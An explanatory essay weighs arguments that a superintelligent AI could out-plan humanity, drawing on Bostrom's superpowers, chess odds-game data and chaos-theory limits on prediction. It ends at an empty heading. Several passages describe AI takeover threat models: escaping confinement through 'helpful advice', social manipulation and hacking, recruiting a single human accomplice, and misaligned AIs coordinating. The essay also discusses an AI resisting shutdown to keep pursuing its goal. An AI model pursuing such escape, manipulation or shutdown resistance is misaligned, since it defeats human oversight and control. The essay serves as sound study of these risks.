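# Could a superintelligent AI out-plan humanity? The arguments from social engineering and scientific superiority

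## What the argument claims and where it comes from

A superintelligence is an intellect much better than the best humans in practically every field, including science, strategy and social skill. Researchers in AI safety, the field concerned with keeping AI systems from doing serious harm, have long debated whether people could control one, which includes being able to contain it, correct it, shut it down and decide how it is used. According to one influential argument, people could not, at least where the AI's goals conflict with human ones. On this view, a superintelligence would not need to start out with an army or a robot body, because it could persuade people to act for it, develop science and technology that humans lack, and combine persuasion and technology in plans that reach further ahead than human plans.

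The definition comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. His *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998) lists scientific creativity, general wisdom and social skills among the fields that count, and leaves open what such an intellect would be made of and whether it would be conscious. Companies and the scientific community do not qualify. They can do things that no single person can, but Bostrom did not regard them as intellects, and they are very bad at many things any one person can do, such as holding a live conversation. By the same standard, a program that plays perfect chess is not a superintelligence, and neither is a system that is better than any mathematician at proving theorems but cannot tell when someone has stopped believing what it says.

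### From Good to Bostrom

The idea of superintelligence is older than the word. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, the British statistician I. J. Good (1965) described an "ultraintelligent machine" that could far surpass any person, however clever, at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one of those activities, Good reasoned that such a machine could design a better one, and expected an "intelligence explosion" to follow. Good was hopeful about this. Organism.earth quotes Good as claiming that human survival depends on building the machine early, and as forecasting, wrongly, that it would more probably than not exist within the twentieth century. Good addressed control only in a proviso, writing that the machine would be the last invention people need make, so long as it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

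Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction novelist, thought Good had not followed the idea to its disturbing conclusion. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) wrote that a machine like Good's would no more be humanity's tool than humans are the tools of rabbits or chimpanzees, and expected greater-than-human intelligence between 2005 and 2030. The essay also contains an early dispute about control. Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for proposing molecular manufacturing (building materials and machines by placing molecules with atomic precision), had argued that people could confine superhuman machines physically or by rules, and safely examine and use their results. Vinge replied with a thought experiment in which you are confined to your house and can communicate with the outside only through a limited data link to your masters. They think a million times more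 slowly than you do, so a year of your thinking takes about half a minute of theirs. Vinge had little doubt that within some years of your own time you would come up with "helpful advice" that also set you free. Vinge also expected that built-in rules strict enough to be safe would make a machine clearly less able, so competition would favour machines without them.

Vinge called a mind that is only faster than a human's "weak superhumanity." Strong superhumanity would be a different quality of mind. To illustrate the difference, he asked whether a dog's mind, run at very high speed, would produce any human insight after a thousand years of dog experience.

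In the 2000s a small research organisation, the Singularity Institute (now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute), treated Good's intelligence explosion as a danger to prevent. One of its founders, Eliezer Yudkowsky, set out that aim with Salamon and other colleagues in *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*. Most people now argue about the version that Bostrom (2014) developed at book length in *Superintelligence*. In a review essay also titled *Superintelligence*, the AI researcher Ben Goertzel (2015) traced nearly all of the book's core ideas to Yudkowsky's writings, which had usually put them more bluntly.

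Bostrom's case relies heavily on an analogy with other animals. In a short piece with the same title as his book, Bostrom (2009) observed that humans dominate the planet because of their brains, not their muscles or teeth. The book adds that the fate of gorillas now depends more on people than on gorillas. Bostrom infers that if a fairly small advantage in intelligence gave humans this much power, anything with a much larger advantage over us could be extremely powerful.

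### Three forms and six superpowers

Bostrom distinguishes three ways an intellect could be "much better than the best humans". A speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, but far faster. At ten thousand times human speed, it would read a book in seconds and write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon. At a million times, it would do a thousand years of intellectual work in one working day. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects whose joint performance, across many general domains, vastly exceeds that of any existing group or system. Bostrom imagines MegaEarth, a planet with our technology and a million times our population. If one person in ten billion is a Newton or an Einstein, MegaEarth has 700,000 of them alive at once. This category fits poorly with the 1998 definition, which excluded the scientific community because it is not an intellect. A quality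 superintelligence is at least as fast as a person and vastly smarter, by a margin at least as great as the one between humans and chimpanzees, dolphins or elephants.

Collective intelligence suits problems that split into parts which separate workers can solve and check, while speed suits long chains of steps that must be done in order. In *Superintelligence 5*, a set of notes for an online reading group on Bostrom's book, Katja Grace (2014) gives the example of looking up a fact on the internet. A person running at ten times normal speed finds it ten times sooner, but ten ordinary people searching at once find it only a little sooner than one. Quality is the hardest of the three forms to define, since nobody has met an example above the human range. Bostrom thinks it would solve some problems that no number of ordinary minds could. Any of the three could eventually develop the technology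 to create the other two, so the starting form may matter less than it seems to.

Bostrom sees little use in describing such a system's abilities with an IQ score. If we learned that a future AI had an IQ of 6,455, we would have no idea what it could do. He instead lists six strategically important tasks, and says that a system that excels sufficiently at one of them has the corresponding "superpower".

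| Superpower | Skills involved | What it would make possible |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence amplification | AI programming and research | Raising the system's own intelligence |
| Strategizing | Planning, forecasting, setting priorities | Reaching distant goals against intelligent opposition |
| Social manipulation | Modelling people, rhetoric, persuasion | Recruiting human help; swaying states and organisations; talking its way out of confinement |
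| Hacking | Finding and exploiting security flaws | Taking over computers, money and infrastructure |
| Technology research | Designing advanced technology and the route to it | Military force, surveillance, space colonisation |
| Economic productivity | Any paid intellectual work | Wealth, and the influence and hardware it buys |

*Superintelligence 8* (Grace, 2014) interprets a superpower as an ability that substantially exceeds the combined capabilities of the rest of global civilisation, a much higher standard than outperforming the best individual. An AI could out-argue every living diplomat and still lack the social manipulation superpower if the world's governments, journalists and advertisers together were more persuasive. Bostrom holds that a full-blown superintelligence would have all six superpowers, but this does not follow from the definition of superintelligence, which compares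 the AI with the best humans rather than with all humans combined.

The last of Bostrom's terms is decisive strategic advantage, a lead in technology and other resources large enough to achieve complete world domination. Because the lead is relative, a technology that could have conquered the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today, as the EA Forum's entry *Decisive strategic advantage* points out. An actor with such a lead may also not use it. Bostrom considers the years when only the United States had nuclear weapons, and doubts that it could have turned them into lasting world rule without enormous moral, economic and human costs. Human conspirators must also fear that a smaller group among them will seize power for itself. Bostrom argues that neither problem need stop an AI, because a unified agent has no factions to fear and a large enough technological lead would make the costs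 of conquest small.

### The argument in six steps

Put as premises and a conclusion, the argument runs as follows.

1. An AI could far exceed humans, singly and in groups, in the relevant abilities: social skill, science and technology, and planning.
2. Superiority in social skill would let it direct what people do.
3. Superiority in science would let it create technology that humans could neither match nor foresee.
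4. It could join these abilities in long plans that anticipate human reactions.
5. Human defences, including other AI systems, would not make up the difference.
6. So human control would be implausible if the AI's goals conflicted with ours.

Three of Bostrom's superpowers appear almost unchanged in the argument's premises: social manipulation in the second, technology research in the third and strategizing in the fourth. Intelligence amplification is one way the first premise could come true. It would also be true if AI companies reached superhuman systems through decades of steady work, without the kind of intelligence explosion Good described. A sudden explosion would affect premise 5, since defenders would have less time to prepare.

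The middle premises can also compensate for one another. Bostrom's four-phase takeover story requires only ordinary persuasion, because one accomplice, "a single pair of helping human hands", is enough and the AI can use its technology for everything else. Either a low ceiling on persuasion or consistently slow technological progress would therefore weaken the argument, but neither alone would refute it. No other premise can substitute for premise 5, because the conclusion fails if the defence is good enough, however able the AI is.

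The conclusion is also weaker than it may sound. An "implausible" outcome is still possible, and humans could lose control of an AI without a takeover, an outcome in which AI systems gain lasting power over humanity's future against human wishes. For example, an AI that nobody can switch off might still lack the means to rule anyone.

The argument concerns what a superintelligence could do if its goals conflicted with ours. Whether it would have such goals is a separate question, and Bostrom also treats it separately. In his chapter on superpowers, he supposes that an AI wants to take control of the world "for some reason", and he leaves the reason to the next chapter.

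That second question is the problem of misalignment. A misaligned AI is one whose goals conflict with what its makers or humanity want, whether or not it is hostile. Brundage (2015), in *Taking superintelligence seriously*, a review of Bostrom's book, sets out the two theses behind the worry. The orthogonality thesis is that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. In principle, a mind as able as Einstein's could have the sole aim of counting the blades of grass in a yard. The instrumental convergence thesis is that agents with very different final goals would have reason to pursue some of the same intermediate goals, such as preserving themselves and acquiring resources. The grass-counter has a reason to resist being switched off, because it could no longer count. An ordinary instruction taken too literally could also produce a conflict. Brundage repeats an example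 from Bostrom's colleague Stuart Armstrong, in which an AI told to keep people "safe and happy" seals them in concrete coffins on heroin drips. These arguments don't establish how often real training methods produce misaligned goals. If developers could reliably build AIs whose goals match what people want, the danger might be small even if all six steps were correct.

### Where the critics disagree

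Some critics doubt the first premise. In a 2015 remark quoted by Brundage, the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, who later became a prominent voice for caution about AI, suggested that exponentially growing complexity might limit intelligence. Computers might then become as smart as people, with quicker access to far more knowledge, but no smarter. Others question whether the premise has a clear meaning. *Critique of Superintelligence Part 1* argues that Bostrom shifts between three conceptions of intelligence, including the ability to do most human cognitive tasks and a quantity measurable along a single dimension.

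The computer scientist Ernest Davis disputes the step from intelligence to power, on which premises 2 and 3 both depend. In a passage that Grace reproduces, Davis points out that brains grew a great deal before humans appeared, without any comparable gain in power. Davis asks whether a superintelligence might stand to us as an elephant does to a mouse, rather than as a human does to a mouse. Sceptics of premise 2 say that people are stubborn, and that even a perfect speaker would soon reach the limit of what words can make them do. Sceptics of premise 3 say that science and engineering depend on experiments, materials and factories, which intelligence cannot speed up much. Critics of premise 4 say that the world is too unpredictable for long plans to work.

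Premise 5 draws the most varied opposition, including Drexler's case for confinement. The economist Robin Hanson, as reported by Brundage, holds that intelligence is a name for many separate mental skills that can't all be improved in one place, so no single project is likely to pull far ahead of the rest of the world. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, took a middle position in the discussion under Grace (2014), *Superintelligence 7*. He accepted that a very fast jump in capability would bring a decisive strategic advantage, especially if it surprised most of the world, but saw little reason to treat AI as exceptional without such a jump. In his view, a company that grew economically dominant is more likely to have its assets seized by force than to start stealing everyone else's. In a 2007 talk transcribed by a commenter in the same discussion, the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro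 granted that humans probably could not monitor machines that think faster than they do, and proposed that AIs monitor one another under a shared constitution.

Goertzel does not dispute the claims about ability, and agrees that superhuman AI would differ from us far more than Einstein differs from the village idiot. But Goertzel objects that Bostrom and Yudkowsky often write as though they had shown that disaster is likely, when they have shown only that it is possible.

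## How large an ability gap could be, and how to measure it

The argument's first premise is that an AI could far exceed humans in the abilities that matter. Writers who accept this premise often describe the gap in orders of magnitude (factors of ten). In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad quotes Richard Loosemore and Ben Goertzel, who set a minimum target of two to three orders of magnitude above the human level, and David Chalmers, who considered a machine at least as far beyond the cleverest human as that human is beyond a mouse.

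These claims are hard to interpret because intelligence has no agreed unit. Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) describes two difficulties. First, researchers disagree about what intelligence is. François Chollet, for example, defines it as how efficiently a system learns new abilities, rather than the abilities it already has. Second, even if everyone agreed on how to rank AI systems by intelligence, the ranking would not show how far apart they are, just as the order in which runners finish does not give their times.

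An ability gap is easier to measure for two of Bostrom's three forms of superintelligence. Anyone can count copies of a system or time how fast it works, so "a thousand times more" has a plain meaning for those two forms, but not for the third, quality of thought.

### Speed and numbers

The best-known figures come from Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic. *The Adolescence of Technology* repeats a definition of "powerful AI" from a 2024 essay, which Amodei summarizes as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". Such a system would be smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields. The hardware used to train it could run millions of instances, each working at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed, though slow equipment and software might hold them back.

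At the low end, one million instances running at ten times human speed would do 10 million person-years of thinking in a calendar year, or about 27,000 person-years every day. At a hundred times human speed, the yearly total would be 100 million. Both figures understate the gap because they assume a person thinks round the clock, while someone who works 2,000 hours a year is at work for less than a quarter of the year.

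Speed and the number of copies contribute equally to that total, but only speed lets a single line of thought go further in a given time. A million instances at ten times human speed do as much thinking in a year as 100,000 instances at a hundred times human speed. In that year, though, each slower instance can take a line of thought only as far as one person could in ten years, while each faster instance can take it as far as one person could in a hundred.

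Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, argues in his Cold Takes blog essay *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* that AIs no cleverer than people could defeat humanity through numbers alone. Training an AI takes far more computing power than running it. Using estimates from a report by Ajeya Cotra, and assuming that human-level AI arrives around 2036, Karnofsky calculates that whoever trained the first such system could use the same computing power to run several hundred million copies for about a year. That is 5 to 10% of the world's working-age population. The copies could then earn money to rent more hardware, and find ways to run on less of it. Amodei's estimate of millions of instances at 10 to 100 times human speed also comes to tens or hundreds of millions of human equivalents.

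One objection is that people could unplug the servers. Karnofsky accepts that this would make things harder for the AIs, but expects that such a large population would find human allies or property the authorities couldn't reach. Another objection is that many companies and governments would have their own AIs, which would keep one another in check. Karnofsky answers that this wouldn't help if the AIs share goals that conflict with ours and are willing to coordinate. He openly assumes that they would do so "for some weird reason". His conclusion depends heavily on that assumption, because several hundred million copies working for rival owners on unrelated tasks are not one side in a conflict.

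It is also unclear how much such a population would achieve, because results do not grow in proportion to person-years of thought. Researchers working at the same time duplicate one another's efforts and spend time coordinating, which economists call the stepping-on-toes effect. In Charles Jones's 1995 growth model, the rate of discovery depends on the number of researchers raised to a power λ (lambda), which is at most 1. If λ were one half, a hundred times as many researchers would make discoveries only ten times as fast. The effect might be larger for copies of a single model than for people, because the copies start with the same knowledge and habits, or smaller, because they could share their work instantly.

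Easy discoveries also tend to come first. Thorstad reports that American regulators approved more than forty new drugs per billion dollars of research spending in the 1950s and fewer than one per billion in the 2000s, after adjusting for inflation. And faster thinking does not speed up every step. Suppose a project takes ten months, including one month of waiting for an experiment to finish. An AI that worked a hundred times as fast as people would cut the other nine months to less than three days, but the project would still take more than a month. That is about nine times faster overall, and even infinite speed would make the project only ten times faster.

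### What a chess rating measures

Running an AI faster or in more copies produces more of the kind of thinking that people already do. A commenter in the online discussion *Dario Amodei — Machines of Loving Grace* complained that Amodei seems to expect AIs to spend years being much faster than the smartest humans but only a bit smarter, and gives no reason why they should not become radically smarter. To judge how much radically smarter AIs would add, we would need a way to measure the quality of thinking. Results in competitive games provide such a measure, at least for the skill of winning those games.

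Chess players use Elo ratings, which are calculated from results. If a win counts as 1 and a draw as one half, a player's expected score in a game is

expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(D/400))

where D is the opponent's rating minus the player's own. Two equal players each expect 0.5. A player who is 200 points behind expects about 0.24, and one who is 400 points behind expects one eleventh, or 9%.

Stafford's *Superhuman intelligence already exists* reports that the highest chess rating any human has reached is Magnus Carlsen's 2882, while the best engines are above 3600. Against an engine rated exactly 3600, Carlsen at his peak would be 718 points behind. The Elo formula gives him an expected score of 1/(1 + 10^(718/400)), or about 1.6%, which is equivalent to about three draws in a hundred games. The estimate is rough because engines earn their ratings mainly against other engines.

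Chess therefore gives "orders of magnitude better" an exact meaning. Every 400 points multiplies the odds by ten, so the engine is 62 times better than Carlsen, the best human, or nearly two orders of magnitude. Its rating is only 25% higher than his. Both figures describe the same gap, and neither scale is the true one. Human ability also varies widely. A strong club player, whom Stafford puts at around 1800, is further below Carlsen than Carlsen is below the engine.

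### Starting without a piece

An expected score of 1.6% is for a game that begins with equal pieces. In a conflict with a misaligned AI, however, people would start with nearly all the factories, weapons and legal authority. Chess players can measure how much material a gap in skill is worth by playing handicap games, which they call odds games. The volunteers behind Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine, run versions of it that begin without a knight, a rook or the queen.

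These versions improved quickly. In March 2024 the grandmaster David Navara beat the first knight-odds version in a match of fast games, with six wins, two losses and two draws. In December Awonder Liang, a grandmaster with almost the same rating, had one win, six losses and seven draws. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela vs GM Joel Benjamin* (2025) attributes the improvement to a new neural network trained specifically for odds play.

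Since then the engine has beaten some of the world's best players at blitz, in which each side has only a few minutes. *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela* (Kaufman, 2025) reports that Hikaru Nakamura lost 14–2 when Leela played without a knight and 9.5–4.5 when it played without a rook. Nakamura drew a match of even faster games in which Leela had no queen. In early 2026 the project offered $300 to the first strong titled player to finish ahead over 30 games in which Leela started without its queen and the opponent started without a knight. Several grandmasters tried, and Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) lists only one winner, Jeffery Xiong, who scored 20–14 after losing on the first day.

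Humans do much better when they have time to think. In January 2025 Joel Benjamin, a former United States champion, beat the knight-odds version of Leela with two wins, one loss and five draws in games that gave him an hour plus thirty seconds a move. Larry Kaufman, a grandmaster who helps run the project, reported the score in the forum thread *GM Joel Benjamin vs Leela Knight Odds Classical match* (2025). He added that Fabiano Caruana, then ranked second in the world, had just scored half a point in nine blitz games at the same handicap.

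The largest slow test took place that November, when strong players at a Jerusalem club had ninety minutes each, plus thirty seconds a move. Playing without a rook, Leela won 18 games, drew 8 and lost 5. Against the titled players alone, it won 9, drew 5 and lost 3. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) adds that nobody beat it with an accuracy score below 97%, while some players who scored 90 to 92% lost. The project estimates that a slow match would be even against a player rated about 2400 if Leela starts without a rook, and about 2600 if it starts without a knight. Leela's results at rook odds were about 600 points better at blitz. It also played at blitz speed in Jerusalem, so nearly all the extra time there went to the humans.

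So extra material can offset skill, but how much is needed depends on the time available and the engine. A knight is enough for a strong grandmaster who has hours to think, but not nearly enough for Caruana or Nakamura in a few minutes. Navara won with an extra knight in March 2024, but nine months later a player of the same strength lost with the same advantage.

A takeover would differ from chess in some ways that favour people and some that favour the AI. Unlike chess players, people might be able to switch off their opponent or bring in reinforcements partway through. The AI might be able to invent new technology or persuade some people to change sides, which have no equivalent in chess. The AI would also lack a chess engine's practice against people. Leela's odds versions had played more than a million games by December 2025, and its developers choose its openings partly by how well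 they work against people. An AI that tried to overpower humanity would have no such record of earlier attempts to learn from.

### Headroom

An AI can far outperform the best humans at a task only if the task has a lot of headroom, meaning that the best humans fall far short of the best performance physically possible. AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023) contrasts three games. Noughts and crosses has no headroom, because most people learn as children how to force a draw, and a superintelligence could do no better than draw against them. Chess has a lot of headroom. Engines already play at least 700 rating points above the best human, and nobody knows how much more improvement is possible. Pinball has little headroom for planning, because the ball's path becomes unpredictable after a few bounces, however intelligent the planner.

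A machine could still beat people at pinball by reacting faster, or by keeping the ball away from the parts of the table where its path is hardest to predict, so a low ceiling on prediction does not always mean a low ceiling on results. AI Impacts also distinguishes how high the ceiling is from how steeply skill rises with intelligence. A task might leave plenty of room for improvement but require an enormous increase in intelligence to achieve it.

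Even a superintelligence could not be much better than people at tasks that people already do almost as well as possible. The first premise requires room for improvement only in social skill, science and technology, and planning, and the amount of room may differ greatly among these areas.

### From one ability to the rest

A gap on one task is weak evidence of a gap on others. Chess engines have been better than the best humans since 1997, but their skill has given them no ability outside chess. It doesn't transfer reliably even within chess. The first knight-odds version of Leela used an ordinary network that was far above human level in normal chess, and Navara beat it comfortably. The engine needed separate training to play well from behind. People's abilities are also uneven. Thorstad remarks that many of Alan Turing's contemporaries were more intelligent than he was but much less capable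 of designing intelligent machines.

Today's leading AI systems are different because developers train them on a very wide range of tasks. Amodei reports that as developers add computing power and training tasks, the systems get predictably better "at essentially every cognitive skill we are able to measure". This is good evidence that progress in one ability now tends to come with progress in others, though abilities may not all pass the human level by the same margin or at the same time. The evidence also covers only skills that someone can measure, and a five-year plan or a slow campaign of persuasion is much harder to evaluate than a proof or a computer program.

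### Would the gap grow by itself?

Many people who expect a very large gap expect AI to produce it through an intelligence explosion of the kind Good described. In one of Bostrom's models, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, has grown a thousandfold by 17.9 months and approaches infinity at 18. Thorstad considers it an extraordinary claim that self-improving AIs will quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. He thinks the claim needs extraordinary evidence, and doubts that its defenders have any.

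His reasons include the falling productivity of research and the slow steps that hold up a whole process. AI research would face both, because ideas run out no matter who is looking for them. Between 1971 and 2014 the productivity of semiconductor research fell eighteenfold, and the industry kept improving chips only by using vastly more money and labour. Another reason is physical limits. The smallest transistors are now only about ten times as wide as an atom, and a circuit can take only so much energy before it overheats.

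Thorstad's last doubt is about how much performance improves with added computing power. He cites a survey by Neil Thompson and colleagues, which found that exponential growth in computing power brought only linear gains in performance in chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil reservoir modelling. If intelligence follows the same pattern, computing power would have to grow far faster than exponentially for intelligence to grow exponentially.

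For chess and Go, how fast progress appears depends largely on the choice of scale. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* points out that an Elo rating is the logarithm of a player's strength, so an engine that gains the same number of points every year is exponentially improving its odds of beating a fixed opponent. That reply does not cover weather forecasts or oil reservoirs, where performance is not measured in Elo. It also does not meet one of Thorstad's demands, which is that defenders explain why a large number on their chosen scale would bring great power.

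Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) addresses the falling yield of research more directly. It examines what would happen if AIs did all the work of AI research on a fixed stock of chips. Better software lets the same chips run more AI researchers, who improve the software further. In the simplest model of this loop, software efficiency, A, grows at a rate proportional to A^(1 + λ − β), where λ is the stepping-on-toes exponent from Jones's model and β (beta) measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. Growth is faster than exponential if λ is larger than β, and slower than exponential if λ is smaller.

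Thorstad is right that β is above zero, but an explosion requires only that β be smaller than λ. The Forethought report estimates that the efficiency of language models has been doubling about every six months, and that software has probably been improving faster than the research effort behind it has grown. On those figures, the loop would speed up. The main obstacles the report identifies are that fixed hardware limits how many experiments can run at once and that training each new model can take months. It predicts that better algorithms will ease both, which is plausible but less well supported than the historical trends.

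Even so, a growth curve like Bostrom's is unlikely. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* proves that when improvement comes in separate rounds, capability cannot approach infinity by a fixed date unless the time per round shrinks towards zero. Training and testing a new system will always take some time. Growth could still be faster than exponential for a while. *What remains of the singularity hypothesis?*, a reply to Thorstad and other philosophical critics, calls the most extreme scenarios highly improbable but finds it credible that self-improvement could quickly change AI capabilities enough to matter for safety.

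Models of this loop mostly track efficiency, so they predict an explosion in the amount of AI labour, with many more copies each thinking roughly as well as before. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* treats that as a lower bound, since the AIs could also work on becoming more intelligent. But the models mostly leave this out, so the case for rapid growth in intelligence is weaker than the case for rapid growth in the number of copies.

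## Long-range planning in an unpredictable world

An AI can plan only as far ahead as the world is predictable, however many copies of it there are and however well each one thinks. The argument's fourth premise is that a superintelligence could combine persuasion and technology in long plans that anticipate how people will react. Critics answer that the world is too unpredictable for such plans. Chaos theory, the mathematics of systems that magnify small errors, makes this objection precise.

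Unpredictability undermines some kinds of plans more than others. Suppose you want to drive across a large city by six o'clock. If you plan the exact second at which you will reach every traffic light, the plan fails as soon as a delivery van blocks the road, because every later step relies on the earlier ones. You could instead leave early with a full tank and let a navigation app change the route as traffic changes. This plan requires almost no predictions about individual lights, and it will probably get you there.

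A chain of exact predictions quickly becomes less reliable as it grows. If each step has a 90% chance of going as predicted, a chain of twenty steps has a 12% chance of holding, and a chain of fifty has about half a percent. The planning horizon is how far ahead a plan can depend on specific predictions before they become no better than general rules of thumb. For the list of traffic lights, it is a few minutes. The driver with the app has the same horizon but is hardly affected by it.

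Stories about superintelligence sometimes rely on the first kind of plan. AI Impacts describes one in which an AI confined to a box says something that makes its keeper use a slightly different tone of voice with the next person they meet. This sets off a sequence of events that no human could follow, ending with tiny factories able to kill everyone. AI Impacts calls the idea ridiculous because the AI would have to predict something unpredictable somewhere along the chain. It also concedes that few people's worries about AI depend on such a story.

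### Twelve bounces

In a chaotic system, tiny differences in the starting state grow exponentially, so detailed prediction fails after a finite time. Jeffrey Heninger (2023), a researcher at AI Impacts, analysed the example of a simplified pinball table. Three round disks stand in a triangle, and the ball bounces between them without friction. Each disk has a radius R of 2 centimetres, and the gap L between disks is at least 5 centimetres. The aim is to keep the ball bouncing for as long as possible.

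Imagine two balls that approach a disk on parallel paths, a tiny distance d apart. Because the disk is curved, they strike it at slightly different angles, and the difference is at least d/R. A ball leaves a surface at the same angle at which it arrived, so the bounce doubles this difference. By the time the balls have crossed the gap to the next disk, they are at least 2L/R times as far apart as they were before. With Heninger's measurements, 2L/R is 5, so

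error after N bounces ≥ 5^N × starting error

An atom is about a ten-billionth of a metre across. After twelve bounces, an error of that size grows by a factor of 5^12, or roughly 244 million, to 2.4 centimetres. That is more than the radius of a disk, so a ball that should have hit the middle of a disk might miss it completely. A better computer would not help, since the geometry is already simple. Better instruments would soon stop helping too, because Heisenberg's uncertainty principle implies that measuring the ball's position more precisely than an atom's width makes its velocity less certain, which ruins the prediction after a similar number of bounces.

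The same reasoning gives a general formula. If errors grow by a factor g at each step, and a prediction becomes useless once the error reaches a size D, then the number of steps anyone can predict is

N = log(D / starting error) / log(g)

The horizon therefore grows only with the logarithm of precision. In Heninger's game, measuring the ball 1,000 times more precisely adds log(1,000)/log(5), or about 4.3 bounces. A player who can place the ball to within a tenth of a millimetre can predict about three bounces. Atomic precision, which is a million times finer, raises the total only to about twelve.

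Weather is the classic natural example. In *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, Heninger and Johnson (2023) report that after about ten days, detailed simulations of the atmosphere predict the weather less well than the historical average for the same place. Forecasts have improved steadily over the decades, while the computing power used to make them has grown exponentially. Heninger and Johnson guess that the extra power was needed because forecasting gets exponentially harder with each added day.

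Some features of a chaotic system can still be predicted. Nobody can forecast the weather in Madrid on a particular day next July, but it will almost certainly be hotter than in January. An insurer can make money by estimating how many houses will burn down, without knowing which ones. Heninger and Johnson expect that a superintelligence could be better than people at finding such statistical patterns, though in some chaotic systems the statistics themselves shift unpredictably.

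How far ahead a chaotic system can be predicted also depends on how fast errors grow. AI Impacts notes that the slow churning of rock inside the Earth may be chaotic, but probably on a timescale of at least 100,000 years, too long to limit any human plan. Nobody has calculated a comparable figure for an economy, a government or a war. Heninger and Johnson admit that most systems people care about are messier than the textbook examples and that claims about them are harder to prove. The pinball result proves that some limits on prediction exist, but it does not establish how far ahead a superintelligence could predict an election.

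### The AI chief executive

*AI will change the world, but won't take it over*, written by the computer scientists Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman in November 2022, is the best-known attempt to apply this idea to business and politics. They expected AI to overtake people in software engineering, hacking, marketing and parts of science, and they accepted for the sake of argument that someone might build an AI able to carry out strategies lasting years. But they doubted that such an AI would be much better at strategy than people are.

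Barak and Edelman argue that the value of intelligence depends on how far ahead a decision requires someone to predict. Prediction errors grow with the horizon until even the best forecaster does no better than a simple rule of thumb, and beyond that point more intelligence adds little. They cite Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who studies forecasting, who advises forecasters to skip questions that a rule of thumb can answer and those where even sophisticated statistics do no better than random guessing, and to focus on the questions in between, where effort is most useful. In their view, engineering, law and medicine mostly fall in this middle range, while much of what heads of companies and countries do lies beyond it.

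Barak and Edelman compare two ways of using AI to run a company. An AI adviser simulates the effects of decisions and recommends some of them, with reasons that a person can check. It might suggest selling a product at a loss to gain market share, and the managers can then see whether market share rises. An AI chief executive instead chooses a whole strategy that has no short justification. As with a queen sacrifice in chess, the only full explanation might be an enormous tree of moves and countermoves, and the company would see the benefit only if it followed the strategy to the end. They see little evidence that such strategies work outside games, where far more is unpredictable, and they doubt that a sensible board would follow one blindly.

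The evidence about people comes from cognitive tests that the Swedish army gave to young men. Dal Bó and colleagues matched the scores to the men's later occupations.

| Occupation | Average score, in standard deviations above the mean | Annual earnings (kronor) |
|---|---|---|
| Medical doctors | 1.2 | 640,000 |
| Economists | 1.0 | 530,000 |
| Lawyers and judges | 0.9 | 568,000 |
| Chief executives, 250 or more employees | 0.85 | 1,926,000 |
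| Members of parliament | 0.7 | 802,000 |
| Mayors | 0.6 | 679,000 |
| Chief executives, 25 to 249 employees | 0.6 | 1,046,000 |
| Chief executives, 10 to 24 employees | 0.4 | 675,000 |

The heads of large companies earned three times as much as doctors but scored lower. Barak and Edelman argue that if fast, accurate processing of information were the key to leadership, companies would choose their leaders from the top 0.1%, about three standard deviations above the mean.

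This is the weakest part of their case. Companies want leaders who are intelligent, but also persuasive and experienced, and few people are outstanding in every respect. Suppose a board wants someone who is one in a thousand, and cares equally about three unrelated qualities. A person in the top tenth for each quality is that rare, but the top tenth begins only 1.3 standard deviations above the mean. So the average chief executive could fall well short of the top 0.1% in intelligence even if intelligence were valuable at every level. AI Impacts makes a similar point about a trade-off between intelligence and charisma. The table also shows that chief executives of larger companies have higher average scores, which counts against their case. And we can't infer much from human scores about a mind far outside the human range.

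### Long-term AI against assisted humans

Barak and Edelman's more important claim is that the real contest would be between an AI with long-term goals and humans who have powerful short-term AI. Stories of AI takeover usually set an AI against people as they are today, but people would have AI too. Much of it could consist of systems with only short-term goals, such as designing a bridge or finding a flaw in a program, and people can check work like that soon after it is finished. If most of the benefit of AI lies in short-term work, both sides get most of it, and the long-term AI has an advantage only in strategy, where intelligence helps least.

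Barak and Edelman also doubt that ordinary training would produce great strategists. In reinforcement learning, a system tries actions and receives a reward for good results. If each action carries a 1% risk of a dead end, a random sequence of 100 actions avoids one about 37% of the time, and a sequence of 1,000 about 0.004%. A system that had to wait years for its reward would almost never learn anything. AlphaZero, the program that taught itself chess and Go, could return to the same position and try again, which nobody can do with a company or a country. Since 2022, AI developers have relied heavily on reinforcement learning outside games, but mostly for tasks such as mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answer quickly. That fits Barak and Edelman's expectation about where progress would come first, but it does not rule out systems that learn long-term strategy from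 books and records.

The history of chess is a warning about the partnership between human leaders and AI advisers that Barak and Edelman have in mind. In the 1990s and 2000s, teams of a human and an engine consistently beat engines playing alone. Barak and Edelman mention in a footnote that no major tournament for such teams seems to have taken place since AlphaZero, presumably because the human would be superfluous. They would reply that business strategy is not chess, but a human leader with AI advisers faces a similar problem. A chief executive can read about only a small fraction of what happens in a large company. If the leader relies on short summaries, the decision can take into account only what the summaries include. If the leader simply approves what the advisers recommend, the advisers are setting the strategy, and a group of short-term systems is in effect acting as a long-term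 one.

Heninger, whose work on chaos supports part of the argument, does not accept its conclusion either. According to the AI Impacts page from Heninger's investigation, humans aided by narrow AI are unlikely to be able to compete with a superintelligence. People are bad at many things that are not inherently unpredictable, and intelligence gives some advantage even where there is chaos. Working out which rules of thumb to use, and when, is itself difficult. On this view, Barak and Edelman have shown that the gap in strategy might be smaller than people assume, but not that it is close to zero.

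### Steering instead of predicting

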